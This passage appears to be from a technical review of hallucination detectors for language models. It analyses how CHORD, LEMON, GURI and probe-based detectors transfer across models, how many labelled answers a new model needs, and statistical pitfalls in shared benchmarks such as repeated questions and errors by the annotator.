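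Bar-Shalom and colleagues used these running scores to cut answers off when a hallucination seemed likely. For Llama-2-13B's answers to questions, they chose a threshold that let users see 90% of the text on average. The share of hallucinated content fell by more than 43%, and 73% of answers still appeared in full. This kind of threshold avoids the calibration problem in the three-headed example, because unlabelled answers are enough to find the threshold that shows a given share of the text. Measuring how much hallucination remains in that text still requires labels.

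### Hidden states in a common format

Hidden states hold more information than attention weights or output probabilities, but they are the hardest signal to compare across models. ACT-ViT treats an answer's hidden states like an image, with layers along one side and tokens along the other. It converts these images to a common format and trains a shared network on labelled answers from many models. The numbers in the images can still mean different things in different models, so ACT-ViT uses some labelled answers from a new model to adapt to it.

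CHORD aims to do without them. ACT-ViT processes an answer's hidden states as a grid, while Deng and colleagues designed CHORD to use the relationships between different parts of those states. They first take the hidden states of three late tokens at three middle layers, which gives nine hidden states per answer. They then zero-pad each one to 8,192 numbers, as described earlier, and cut it into 64 blocks of 128 numbers, for a total of 576 blocks.

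Each block becomes a node in a graph, and every node connects to every other. Each connection records how far apart the two blocks are in layer, token and position within the vector, and how similar their contents are, measured by cosine similarity and distance. An attention network then updates each node with information from the other nodes and the connections. CHORD pools the 576 nodes into one vector and converts it into a probability that the answer is true.

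The training procedure also uses a form of meta-learning to help the detector transfer to new models. At each step, it sets aside one of the training models, updates the detector on the others, and favours updates that also improve results on the model set aside.

Deng and colleagues tested CHORD in the same leave-one-family-out comparison as the ordinary detectors. The table's baseline is InterrogateLLM, which reconstructs the question from the answer and had the best average among the methods that need no labels.

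| Target model | InterrogateLLM | CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.707 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.737 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.709 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.715 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.717 | 0.809 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.709 | 0.788 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.711 | 0.796 |

CHORD scored highest on every benchmark for every model. Its lead was largest on tasks where the model had to call software tools (0.856 against 0.742) and smallest on programming problems (0.734 against 0.694), where a small error can break a program that otherwise looks right.

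CHORD's average of 0.804 on unseen models is higher than GURI's or LEMON's, though the tests differ, and it was compared against a stronger baseline. But CHORD's training included the benchmarks used to test it. When Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed and tested CHORD on a benchmark absent from training, it scored 0.780. They did not test it on an unseen model and an unseen benchmark together, the condition in which GURI lost its advantage.

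### Does CHORD's explanation hold?

Deng and colleagues argue that hidden states mean different things in different models, while the relations among them are similar. They support this with a simpler construction that has no learned connections. For two tokens t and u with hidden states h_t and h_u, they define a relation

R(t, u) = exp(−|t − u| / τ) · ‖h_t − h_u‖

which is large when the tokens are close together in the text but have very different hidden states. The constant τ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance in the text. These relations then serve as weights in an average over r selected tokens:

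z = (1/r) Σ_t Σ_{u≠t} [R(t, u) / Σ_{v≠t} R(t, v)] · h_u

On five pairs of models, a detector trained on one model's z scored 0.62 to 0.67 when tested on the other model's z, while a detector using raw hidden states scored 0.47 to 0.52. A version that combined relations across layers, tokens and blocks scored 0.69 to 0.73.

The formula does not explain that improvement. The relations are comparable across models, since rotating all the hidden states leaves every distance unchanged, but z does not contain them. z is an average of hidden states, with weights that add up to 1, so it is still a vector in the coordinates of the model that produced it. With only two tokens, each has a single neighbour, so z is (h_1 + h_2)/2 whatever the distance between them.

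Suppose B's hidden states are A's hidden states rotated by Q. The weights are then the same in both models, so z_B = Q z_A. A's probe would therefore fail on B's averages in the two-dimensional example from the previous section, just as it failed on B's raw hidden states.

Deng and colleagues also point out that averaging over the tokens makes z independent of their order, but token order was never the obstacle to comparing models. They find that two models share 17% to 30% of an answer's ten nearest neighbours when using z, compared with 3% to 11% when using raw hidden states. This does not settle whether a probe transfers between models, because each model's neighbours are computed from distances or products within that model, and a rotation preserves those. Two models could therefore agree on every neighbour while a probe trained on one scored 0.50 on the other.

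A signal can agree more across models and still transfer worse. Averages based on relations between layers shared more neighbours across models (10% to 24%) than averages based on relations between blocks (7% to 21%), but they transferred worse, scoring 0.56 to 0.60 compared with 0.64 to 0.67.

The averages must transfer for some other reason, and the length of z is one of several possibilities. Two vectors of length 1 that point the same way average to a vector of length 1, but two at right angles average to one of length 0.71. If hidden states vary more from token to token in false answers, z will be shorter for those answers in every model, and a nonlinear detector can pick up length even when the coordinates are scrambled. This would be a real relation between tokens, and scoring answers on the length of z alone would test for it.

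Models might also share a weak signal in some coordinates, which is easier to see when averaged over many tokens. If so, an equal-weight average of the same tokens would transfer about as well as the relation-weighted one. The detector might also recognise a kind of answer, such as a refusal. Deng and colleagues label "I don't know" as truthful, so spotting refusals improves a detector's score, whichever model wrote them.

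The objection about z applies less to the full CHORD detector, because its connections pass distances and cosines directly to the attention network. The ablations show that these connections matter.

| Version of CHORD | Average AUC on unseen families |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.804 |
| Without one type of connection | 0.759–0.763 |
| Ordinary training in place of meta-learning | 0.727 |
| Without relation-aware attention | 0.708 |

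Without relation-aware attention, CHORD scores 0.708, just below InterrogateLLM's 0.715 but far above the 0.518 of the best ordinary trained detector in the same test. Most of CHORD's advantage over chance therefore remains without the component that is supposed to make transfer possible. Meta-learning may account for much of it, by discouraging the detector from relying on coordinates that work for only one model. Testing a version without either component would help show whether it does.

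A more direct test would apply a random rotation to the target model's hidden states before passing them to the trained detector. Distances between whole hidden states would stay the same, and distances between blocks would change little if the information is spread evenly over the vector. If CHORD relies on relations, its score should barely change. A fall towards 0.50 would mean that it depends on coordinates the models happen to share. The test can reuse the existing scoring labels.

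The evidence for CHORD comes from the team that designed it. Neither *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* nor Bar-Shalom and colleagues include CHORD in their comparisons. Those two studies aren't independent of each other, since three researchers worked on both, and also on LOS-Net and ACT-ViT. An outside group repeating the CHORD experiment would also need to test the detector on questions that weren't used in training with any model. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a detector trained on other models' wrong answers to a question could predict failure without examining the new answer.

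### Closed models

CHORD, ACT-ViT and LEMON cannot directly monitor a model that a company offers only through a paid interface, because the company does not reveal the model's hidden states or attention weights. LOS-Net and GURI could still work if the interface returns the probabilities of the leading candidates, though GURI also needs the candidates' text. Not every commercial interface provides this information.

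The GURI paper tested GURI and LOS-Net on GPT-4.1, whose interface provided the ten most likely candidates for each token. GURI averaged 0.718 and LOS-Net 0.674. GURI led by 0.06 on HotpotQA and 0.08 on NQ-WC, while LOS-Net led by 0.01 on TriviaQA.

However, these detectors were trained on GPT-4.1's own labelled answers. All 18 transfers in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* were between open models, so it is still unknown whether a detector trained on open models works on a closed one.

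For the open models, the researchers rescaled each log-probability by the mean and spread over the model's entire vocabulary. An interface that returns only ten candidates does not provide those two numbers, so the same probability would enter the detector as a different value. Training the detector on quantities that can be computed from ten candidates should fix this, though it might reduce accuracy.

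When an interface returns only text, the practical choice is still to run the answer through an open model, and an ordinary probe on that model is enough.

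## How many labelled examples a new model needs

Labelled answers from a new model are used to train a detector, choose the score at which it flags an answer, and measure how well it works. Labels on older models' answers can replace much of the training data. But they cannot be used to determine how high the detector scores the new model's answers or how often it misclassifies them, so every new model needs some labels of its own.

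### Training a detector from scratch

Obeso and colleagues trained detectors for Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, each on 2,000 labelled long answers from its own model. They trained the detectors for the two Llama models on about 25,000 answers pooled from all five models. The table shows how well each detector detected hallucinations in its own model's answers to the LongFact questions.

| Model | Training answers | Linear probe, AUC | LoRA probe, AUC | LoRA probe, recall at 10% false positives |
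|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2,000 | 0.820 | 0.873 | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2,000 | 0.838 | 0.895 | 66% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,000 | 0.848 | 0.889 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 25,000 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 68% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | About 25,000 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |

The LoRA probe for Qwen performed as well as the one for Llama-3.1-8B with less than a tenth of the training data. The comparison is rough because the models differ and most of the pooled answers came from models other than the one being tested. But it suggests that 2,000 long answers are enough for a LoRA probe to reach most of its potential accuracy. Labelling them at $0.70 each would cost $1,400.

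Smaller sets can also produce a usable detector. Srey and colleagues' biography probe, for example, learned from only 256 labelled claims.

The kind of labelled answers can matter more than how many there are. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on growing numbers of either long answers or short trivia answers. Probes trained on more trivia answers, which are much cheaper to label, got better at detecting errors in long answers. But at every training-set size, they still scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. On trivia questions, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of the trivia-trained ones.

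Part of this difference may come from the choice of trivia questions. Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. The probe was therefore not trained on questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which probably come up often in long answers.

So an old model's labelled long answers may be more useful than fresh labels on the new model's trivia answers. However, the Mistral probe that learned well from Llama's long answers was a LoRA probe, and the learning curves are for linear probes.

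The variety of subjects covered by the labelled examples also matters. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used more than 40 datasets to look for a single linear boundary between a model's true and false outputs. Adding datasets improved the results considerably, while adding examples mattered less. Each experiment used only one model, so the results do not show that variety helps a probe work on a different model. They suggest spreading a fixed number of labels over many subjects.

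### Answers, spans and tokens

The amount of labelled data in 2,000 examples depends on how many labels each example contains. In Obeso and colleagues' long answers, each label covers a span of text, such as a name or a date, and the median span is five tokens long. If each answer contained 20 labelled spans, 2,000 answers would provide 40,000 spans, or roughly 200,000 labelled tokens, while 2,000 trivia answers with one span each would provide only 2,000 spans.

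A simplified calculation shows why a linear probe can use so many. Suppose each hidden state has d numbers, each with a variance of 1 among correct items and among hallucinated ones, and the averages of the two groups lie 2 apart. The probe's weights are the difference between the two averages in the training data. With n independent examples, half of them hallucinated, random error turns these weights away from the ideal direction by an angle θ, where

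cos θ ≈ 1/√(1 + d/n)

The formula for a rotated probe, AUC = Φ(√2·cos θ), then gives the expected performance.

| Independent labelled examples | AUC with d = 4,096 | AUC with d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 40,000 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Actual probes should need fewer examples than the middle column implies, because hidden states vary mostly along a limited number of directions and training methods usually discourage large weights. But spans from the same answer are not independent, so 40,000 of them provide less information than the 40,000 independent examples assumed in the table.

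Labels from earlier models could help even if they aren't enough to train the finished detector. If data from those models narrowed the search to ten useful quantities, 100 labels from the new model would do almost as well as 40,000 (right-hand column).

### Combining old labels with a few new ones

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tried something similar with LEMON, their attention-based detector. Because LEMON averages over a model's attention heads, it cannot learn which of them are most informative. The researchers therefore trained it with an additional output for each training model, in which every head has its own weight. The training objective combined the errors of the two kinds of output:

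L = (1 − α) · L_shared + α · L_specific

Here α sets how much the model-specific outputs count. For a model not used in training, the researchers froze the network and took one number per head from it, or 1,024 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to these numbers, using a few labelled answers from the new model.

With ten labelled answers, this classifier's AUC was 0.022 higher than that of Lookback Lens fitted to the same ten, but with more labels the two performed about equally well. Lookback Lens uses nothing from older models, so in this test the old labels helped only slightly, and only when there were few new ones. The experiment provides little evidence about borrowed text, because every model's attention weights came from its own answers.

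Bar-Shalom and colleagues also report that LEMON performed better with a few labels than with none. Setting α to 0.5 left the shared output as good as before on new models, so a developer could deploy the shared version immediately and add the specific version once labels arrive. Fine-tuning ACT-ViT on a new model's labelled answers is a related approach.

Ten labelled answers may include no hallucinations. The chance of this is about 3% if 30% of the model's answers contain a hallucination, and about 60% if only 5% do. Collecting 100 hallucinated answers would take about 330 labelled answers at the 30% rate and 2,000 at the 5% rate, so more labels are needed as models hallucinate less.

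Labelling only the answers that a borrowed detector scores highly would find mistakes faster, but a test set chosen this way would leave out many of the mistakes the detector misses and make the detector look better than it is. One remedy is to label a known fraction of the low-scoring answers too and give each of them more weight. If the annotator labels every high-scoring answer and one in ten of the others, each labelled low-scoring answer should count ten times.

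A detector can also be adapted using the new model's answers or hidden states without labelling them. *Hidden Question Representations Tell Non-Factuality Within and Across Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents FacLens, which uses a model's hidden states at the question to predict whether its answer will be wrong. Adapting FacLens to another model combines labels from the old model with unlabelled hidden states from the new one. Training optimises predictions on the old model while making the two models' processed hidden states more similar, so that one classifier can work for both.

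Reusing an old model's labels can work only if the new model fails on similar questions, since the labels record the old model's failures. Similar failures are plausible for obscure facts that neither model learned, but much less so for errors that a model makes despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues found that these errors overlap little between models.

### Setting the alarm threshold

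A detector can rank a new model's answers well and still flag far too many correct ones. Suppose that on the old model, detector scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for correct answers and 2 for hallucinated ones. The AUC is then 0.92, and a threshold of 1.28 flags 10% of correct answers and 76% of hallucinated ones.

If every score is 1 higher on the new model, the AUC is still 0.92, but the detector flags 39% of correct items at the old threshold. In a text with 950 correct names and 50 false ones, it raises 95 false alarms and catches 38 false names on the old model. On the new one, it raises about 370 false alarms and catches 48 false names.

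A downward shift in scores is harder to notice than an upward one. If every score falls by 1, the detector catches 39% of hallucinated items instead of 76%, but users may think it has improved because it flags only 1% of correct items.

In *HALMES*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in models that describe images. Their detector uses attention weights to estimate whether a model is about to name an object that is not in the picture. They trained one detector for Qwen3VL-8B and another for InternVL3.5-8B, then tested each on both models.

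| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL | Qwen3VL | 0.913 | 86% | 13% |
| InternVL | Qwen3VL | 0.800 | 83% | 34% |
| InternVL | InternVL | 0.905 | 87% | 20% |
| Qwen3VL | InternVL | 0.857 | 93% | 34% |

These moved detectors did far better than the moved probes described earlier, which scored close to 0.50. A likely reason is that both models have 36 layers of 32 heads and language components derived from Qwen3, so heads in the same position may often have the same function. The test is therefore closer to moving a probe between two fine-tuned versions of one model than between unrelated models.

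The false positive rates rose for different reasons. When the Qwen detector was applied to InternVL, recall also rose, as it would if all scores had shifted upwards. If the scores follow normal distributions as in the example, raising the threshold until the false positive rate returned to 20% would give a recall of about 85%, close to the 87% of InternVL's own detector. The AUC still fell by 0.05, so the new threshold would not fully restore performance.

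When the InternVL detector was applied to Qwen's outputs, its recall fell and its false positive rate rose, so it had become worse at ranking outputs. On the same assumption, a threshold that brought the false positive rate back to 13% would reduce recall from 83% to about 59%. A developer would need to retrain this detector to use it on Qwen.

The two Qwen rows seem to come from different test sets. Their percentages are consistent with 225 text segments per class for the transferred detector and 147 for Qwen's own detector. Even so, a rise from 13% to 34% is much larger than sampling error at those sizes.

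One way to correct a shift without labels is to move the new model's scores until their average matches the old model's. Hu and colleagues make a small adjustment of this kind to the detector's inputs, using the first token of each new answer to update the average and spread from training. If the old threshold is kept, matching averages is safe only when the two models hallucinate about equally often. In the example where the new model's scores are 1 higher, suppose that 10% of the old model's items and 30% of the new model's are hallucinated. Matching the averages then lowers the new scores by 1.4 instead of 1, so the false positive rate drops to 5% and recall falls from 76% to 62%.

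Resetting the threshold properly takes surprisingly few labels. One scores a set of correct items from the new model and places the threshold so that 10% of them lie above it. With m independent items, the standard error of the resulting false positive rate is about

√(0.1 · 0.9 / m)

If the threshold is set so that the detector flags 10% of 100 non-hallucinated items, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the true false positive rate will usually be between 7% and 13%. With 400 items, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. Setting the threshold doesn't require hallucinated items, but they are needed to measure recall, the share of hallucinations the detector catches at that threshold. If recall is 76%, measuring it on 100 hallucinated items gives a standard error of about 4 points.

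### Measuring the detector

Measuring small differences in AUC takes many more labels. A standard formula from Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error of an AUC of size A, measured on n₁ hallucinated and n₀ correct items:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ is the chance that two random hallucinated items both score above the same correct item, which the formula estimates as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one hallucinated item scores above two random correct items, estimated as 2A²/(1 + A). The table applies the formula to an AUC of 0.85.

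| Items in each class | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.028 |
| 200 | 0.019 |
| 500 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 |

The typical losses in Obeso and colleagues' matrix are 0.02 to 0.04. With 50 items per class, the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.04, as large as the biggest of these losses. The standard error of a difference between two separate test sets is √2 times as large. A researcher would need about 1,300 items per class in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.03 at the usual 5% significance level.

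The matrix uses 2,000 test answers per model, each with many labelled details, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the losses it shows. LEMON did worse than token probability on Phi-4-mini, but that test used only 99 answers, so the difference could easily be chance.

Comparing two detectors on the same items requires far fewer labels, because a hard item tends to be hard for both. If the correlation between their AUC estimates is r, the standard error of the difference is

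SE_difference = SE · √(2(1 − r))

when both have the same standard error. With r = 0.8, about 260 items per class are enough to detect the same loss of 0.03. This works for comparing a probe trained on borrowed labels with one trained on the model's own, since both can score the same answers. It does not work when the same detector judges two generators' texts, as in comparisons along a row of the matrix, because the items differ. Giving both generators the same questions may recover some of the advantage.

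A developer may only need to know whether a detector trained on another model's outputs beats a training-free baseline. That takes fewer labelled examples to establish because the gap is usually larger. If the true AUCs are 0.85 and 0.75 and r is 0.5, about 80 examples per class give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These counts assume independent items, which spans from the same answer are not. When a model knows little about a subject, several of its details may be wrong together. If each answer provides k items of a class and the correlation between them is ρ, the usual correction divides the number of items by

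1 + (k − 1)ρ

With 16 correct details per answer and a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between details in the same answer, 1,000 correct details give about as much information as 400 independent ones. This correction for correlation is only approximate for AUC. Resampling whole answers with replacement and recalculating the AUC each time gives a more direct measure of how much the AUC varies.

If a human has to look up each detail, checking five details in each of 100 answers gives a more precise result than checking 25 in each of 20. This matters less when a model labels a whole answer for a fixed price.

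Small test sets also make it risky to compare many settings and keep the best one. Hu and colleagues used their detector to switch a method that suppresses hallucinations on and off, and compared six threshold settings on images set aside for this. The chosen setting left hallucinations in 31% of descriptions, compared with 41% to 49% for the others. All six results are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 images. Each rate would then have a standard error of almost 5 points. Narrowing or widening the chosen gap between the on and off thresholds raised the rate to about 45%, so luck may account for part of that setting's advantage.

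### Errors that more labels do not remove

More labels reduce random error but not the effect of a biased annotator. To check Claude's labels, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in 100 texts adapted from Wikipedia. Claude found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details it checked. In a separate check, a human agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 spans (standard error about 5 percentage points).

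Suppose a fraction a of the items labelled hallucinated are really correct, and these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. In a comparison between such an item and a correct one, the detector can only guess, so

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a)(true AUC − 0.5)

Wrong labels can make a detector appear to transfer poorly. Suppose half of one model's checked details are false and 40% of another's, and that Claude wrongly flags 16% of the correct details from each. Then 14% of the first model's "hallucinated" labels are wrong, and 19% of the second's. A detector with a true AUC of 0.90 on both models would appear to score 0.85 on the first and 0.82 on the second, a drop as large as some of those in the matrix.

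Annotators probably make more mistakes on obscure details, which detectors also tend to score highly. The measured AUC could then be too high instead of too low. Checking some of each generator's labels by hand would show whether error rates differ between generators.

The choice of annotator also affects the results. When Obeso and colleagues relabelled 224 answers with the stronger model Claude Opus 4, the AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the Llama-3.1-8B probe and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the Llama-3.3-70B probe. Researchers who change annotators between models could mistake a difference of this size for an effect of transfer.

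### A budget for one new model

These results support a rough labelling budget for an open model that writes long answers to questions like those in an existing labelled collection. No study has tested this budget as a whole. It assumes that each answer contains 20 checkable details, four of them false, and that the correlation between details of the same class in an answer is 0.1.

| Purpose | New long answers to label | Expected precision | Cost at $0.70 each |
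|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with borrowed labels | 0 | – | $0 |
| Setting the threshold | 50 | False positive rate within about 2 points | $35 |
| Testing | 200 | AUC within about 0.01 | $140 |

The precision figures are one standard error. The answers used to set the threshold must be separate from the test answers, because a threshold chosen to flag 10% of a set of correct answers will flag 10% of that set however badly it does on other answers.

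The zero for training is the least certain entry because it relies mainly on the experiment in which Mistral learned from Llama's answers. If the borrowed detector performs poorly on the 200 test answers, the next step is to label more of the new model's answers in batches of a few hundred, adding each batch to the borrowed training data until performance on a validation set stops improving. Labelling 2,000 answers for training, as Obeso and colleagues did for each of their smaller sets, would bring the total cost to about $1,575, compared with $175 if borrowed labels are enough.

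A short answer with a known reference provides only one label, so the count is different. A test set with 260 wrong answers requires about 1,300 labels if 20% of answers are wrong, and 5,200 if 5% are. At the price Rykov and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's labels, even the larger set would cost about $40. Borrowing labels therefore saves little money here, and a developer can usually afford to train on the new model's own answers.

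## What the results mean for shared hallucination benchmarks

The labelling budget for a new model applies only if someone has already published a suitable collection of labelled answers. Researchers use these collections to train detectors and as benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing detectors. Each collection contains answers only from models available when it was made, which limits what researchers can learn from it about later models.

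### Five public collections

RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 human-labelled answers from six models released in 2023, about 3,000 from each. Obeso and colleagues describe HalluEntity as 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, with the hallucinated names, dates and other entities marked.

LongFact++ is a set of about 22,000 questions without answers. Obeso and colleagues asked their five models these questions and the older LongFact ones, then had Claude label the answers, 22,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The newest of the five models dates from January 2025. Most labels cover a single name, date or number, but some cover a whole clause, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real, so an error in that clause would be about the election or its year.

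PsiloQA is the collection of about 70,000 answers that Rykov and colleagues labeled with GPT-4o. Mu-SHROOM comes from a 2025 research competition in which people marked the hallucinated parts of answers. Both cover 14 languages and have labels on spans of text. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used both to test LEMON on models from unfamiliar families.

| Collection | Testing a detector that reads text | Training a new probe on old answers | Testing weight transfer or shared signals |
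|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Yes | Yes | Four of six generators |
| HalluEntity | One generator only | Very few answers | No |
| LongFact++ answers | Yes | Yes | All five generators |
| PsiloQA | Yes | Yes | Open generators |
| Mu-SHROOM | Yes | Yes | Open generators |

The last column depends on access to the generators, because testing weight transfer or shared signals requires the internal signals of the model that wrote each answer. Researchers can recompute these by running the original prompt and answer through that model, but only if the model is open and they have its exact version. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are closed, which rules out all of HalluEntity and a third of RAGTruth.

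### What old answers can still test

A detector that reads finished text can be tested on these benchmarks at any time. Comparing two such detectors on the same RAGTruth answers shows which is better at finding the mistakes of the six models that wrote them, however old those models are.

A shared benchmark can test a probe on a new model if the old answers are run through that model. But the score then measures how well the probe detects other models' mistakes, which can be easier to detect than the new model's own. For example, a false name is easy to detect when it conflicts with what the new model has learned. The new model's own mistakes come largely from questions it cannot answer, and the benchmark includes such mistakes only where an older model happened to make similar ones. Labels for errors that a model makes despite having learned the answer are also not valid for a new model,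 which may not have learned the same answer.

As models learn more facts, their probes could therefore score higher on a benchmark's old answers without getting better at detecting the mistakes the models still make. The effects of model size in Obeso and colleagues' matrix are consistent with this.

Publishing a collection of labelled answers can also raise scores. If a model is trained after publication, its training data may include the collection's questions, answers and labels, which would help its probe only on those answers.

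### Questions that appear in both training and test

Most of these collections put the same questions to several models. A detector trained on one model's answers can score higher on another model's answers to the same questions by learning which questions are hard.

Suppose models get half of the questions wrong 80% of the time and the other half wrong 20% of the time. A detector could ignore the answers and give every answer to a hard question a high score. Of the hallucinated answers, 80% belong to hard questions, compared with 20% of the correct ones. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

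0.8 · 0.8 + ½ · (0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8) = 0.80

although it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured how much this can matter within one model. They sampled ten answers per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four question sets, and labelled the answers by their similarity to reference answers. They divided the data once with a question-level split, which keeps all ten answers to a question on the same side, and once with an answer-level split, which assigns each answer separately, with 75% going to training. Under the answer-level split, a question has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰) of having answers on both sides.

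They tested ACT-ViT, HARP and their own detector, LOTUS, all of which use hidden states. HARP classifies a small part of the last layer's states. LOTUS compresses the states of nine middle layers into 896 numbers and classifies those. The answer-level split raised the AUC in every case, by 0.008 to 0.133. The table shows Qwen's results on TyDiQA, a set of questions with source passages.

| Detector | Question-level split | Answer-level split |
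|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.799 | 0.918 |
| ACT-ViT | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| LOTUS | 0.879 | 0.947 |

The choice of split changes the detectors' ranking as well as their scores. HARP comes last when the test questions are new, but beats ACT-ViT when the same questions appear in training.

The gain from repeated questions may be smaller when the answers come from different models, because ten answers from one model resemble each other more than answers from ten models would. But if a leave-one-model-out test uses the same questions for every model, all of its questions also appear in training, rather than 94%.

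Obeso and colleagues avoided the problem in their main tests by keeping the test questions out of every model's training data, but for TriviaQA they drew the training and test questions separately for each model. The training data for their two main probes combined answers from several models, so a question in the test for Llama-3.1-8B could have appeared in training with an answer from Llama-3.3-70B. They had also filtered out questions with mixed results, so the question alone determined the label for each model. Repeated questions may have contributed to the LoRA probes' scores of 0.965 and 0.983 on this test, the highest in the study.

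A second measure, within-question AUC, helps expose the shortcut by comparing hallucinated answers only with correct answers to the same question. A detector that scores questions instead of answers gets 0.5. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues found that HARP's AUC for Qwen fell from 0.775 to 0.678 on this measure. LOTUS's AUC fell less, from 0.878 to 0.821. These results come from the question-level split, so HARP had not been trained on the test questions, but some of its score still depended on spotting hard ones.

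In a benchmark with many generators, if each model answers each question once, a detector can raise its within-question AUC by recognising which models make more mistakes. Sampling several answers to each question from each model makes it possible to remove this advantage by comparing only answers from the same model to the same question.

### A change of subject mistaken for a change of model

A detector trained on Llama's trivia answers may do badly on Qwen's legal answers because the model changed, the subject changed, or both. Studies that keep the model fixed show that changing the subject alone can cause a large drop in detector performance.

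In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) studied individual neurons (units inside a model's layers) whose activity earlier research had linked to hallucination. For each of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on neuron activity in one subject and tested it on six: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. The average AUC was 0.783 in the training subject and 0.563 in the others, with a drop of at least 0.16 for every model.

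The code classifiers barely worked even on code, with an average AUC of 0.585. They do not explain the overall result, because the averages without code are still 0.82 and 0.59.

The format of the questions may partly explain how well detectors transfer between tests. The six tests differ in format as well as subject, and in several the model chooses a category. In the finance test it judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, and in the code test whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong choice there is hardly a hallucination in the usual sense. The best transfers were between law and science, at 0.70 and 0.72. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the two subjects share a kind of reasoning, but the two tests also share a multiple-choice format.

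Some classifiers ranked answers backwards. On one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral judgement. Vaddi and Vaddi read this as evidence that the same neurons signal errors in one subject and correct answers in another. A simpler possible explanation for yes-or-no questions is that the classifier learned to detect "yes". It would then rank answers backwards if the model's mistakes were mostly "yes" in one test and mostly "no" in the other. Some of the scores are also based on as few as 26 answers.

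A narrower comparison supports the idea that format matters. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four sets of medical questions and tested each probe on all four. The table shows the Llama-3.1-8B results for three of the sets. MedMCQA and MedQA contain multiple-choice exam questions, while PubMedQA contains questions about the findings of research papers.

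| Trained on | Tested on MedMCQA | Tested on MedQA | Tested on PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 0.859 | 0.762 | 0.630 |
| MedQA | 0.821 | 0.785 | 0.608 |
| PubMedQA | 0.555 | 0.543 | 0.834 |

Moving Llama's probe between the two exams lowered its score by 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as changing the generator did in Obeso and colleagues' matrix. Moving it between exam questions and research questions lowered its score by 0.20 or more, although all the questions are medical. The probes for Meditron-7B, a medical model, however, did poorly even between the two exams, scoring 0.51 and 0.53, but they scored only 0.61 and 0.58 on the exams they were trained on.

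The Meditron results also show the danger of combining sets before calculating an AUC. Vankadaru and colleagues report an AUC of 0.796 for this model over all four sets combined, far above what its probes achieved within either exam. Meditron answered more than 70% of the exam questions incorrectly, but only 5% of the questions in the largest research set. Given these counts, ranking answers only by the error rate of the set they came from would score about 0.77. A benchmark that pools generators with different error rates has the same flaw.

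New detectors may lose less performance when applied to subjects they were not trained on. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) continue the conversation after a model's answer and measure how sharply the model's uncertainty jumps from turn to turn. They report larger jumps after hallucinated answers in every subject they tested, and better transfer between subjects than existing detectors. But continuing the conversation takes computation that a probe does not need, and success across subjects on a single model does not show that the method works across models.

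### One annotator for every model

Claude produced all the labels in the LongFact++ collection, so a detector trained and tested on them can score higher by predicting Claude's labelling mistakes as well as the models' own mistakes. This gain carries over to any other model whose answers Claude labelled, so it can make transfer between models look better than it is.

In the check with planted errors, Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. Suppose that half of the details in a test are false and that Claude makes mistakes at these rates whatever the text says. Then 84% of the details it labels false really are false, and so are 19% of those it labels correct. A perfect detector, which gives every false detail a higher score than every true one, would have a measured AUC of

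(1 + 0.84 − 0.19) / 2 = 0.82

Yet the LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues scored about 0.90, which seems to make them better than perfect.

Most of this paradox disappears on a closer look at the missed errors. Claude first picks out the details to check and then labels them, and it correctly labelled every planted error it picked out. It apparently never picked out the rest. The AUC covers only the details that Claude picked out, so these misses do not affect it. That leaves the false flags. If a fraction f of the details in the test is false, the share of "hallucinated" labels that are wrong is

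a = 0.158(1 − f) / [f + 0.158(1 − f)]

and a perfect detector would score 1 − a/2.

| Share of details that are false | Highest AUC for a perfect detector |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.93 |
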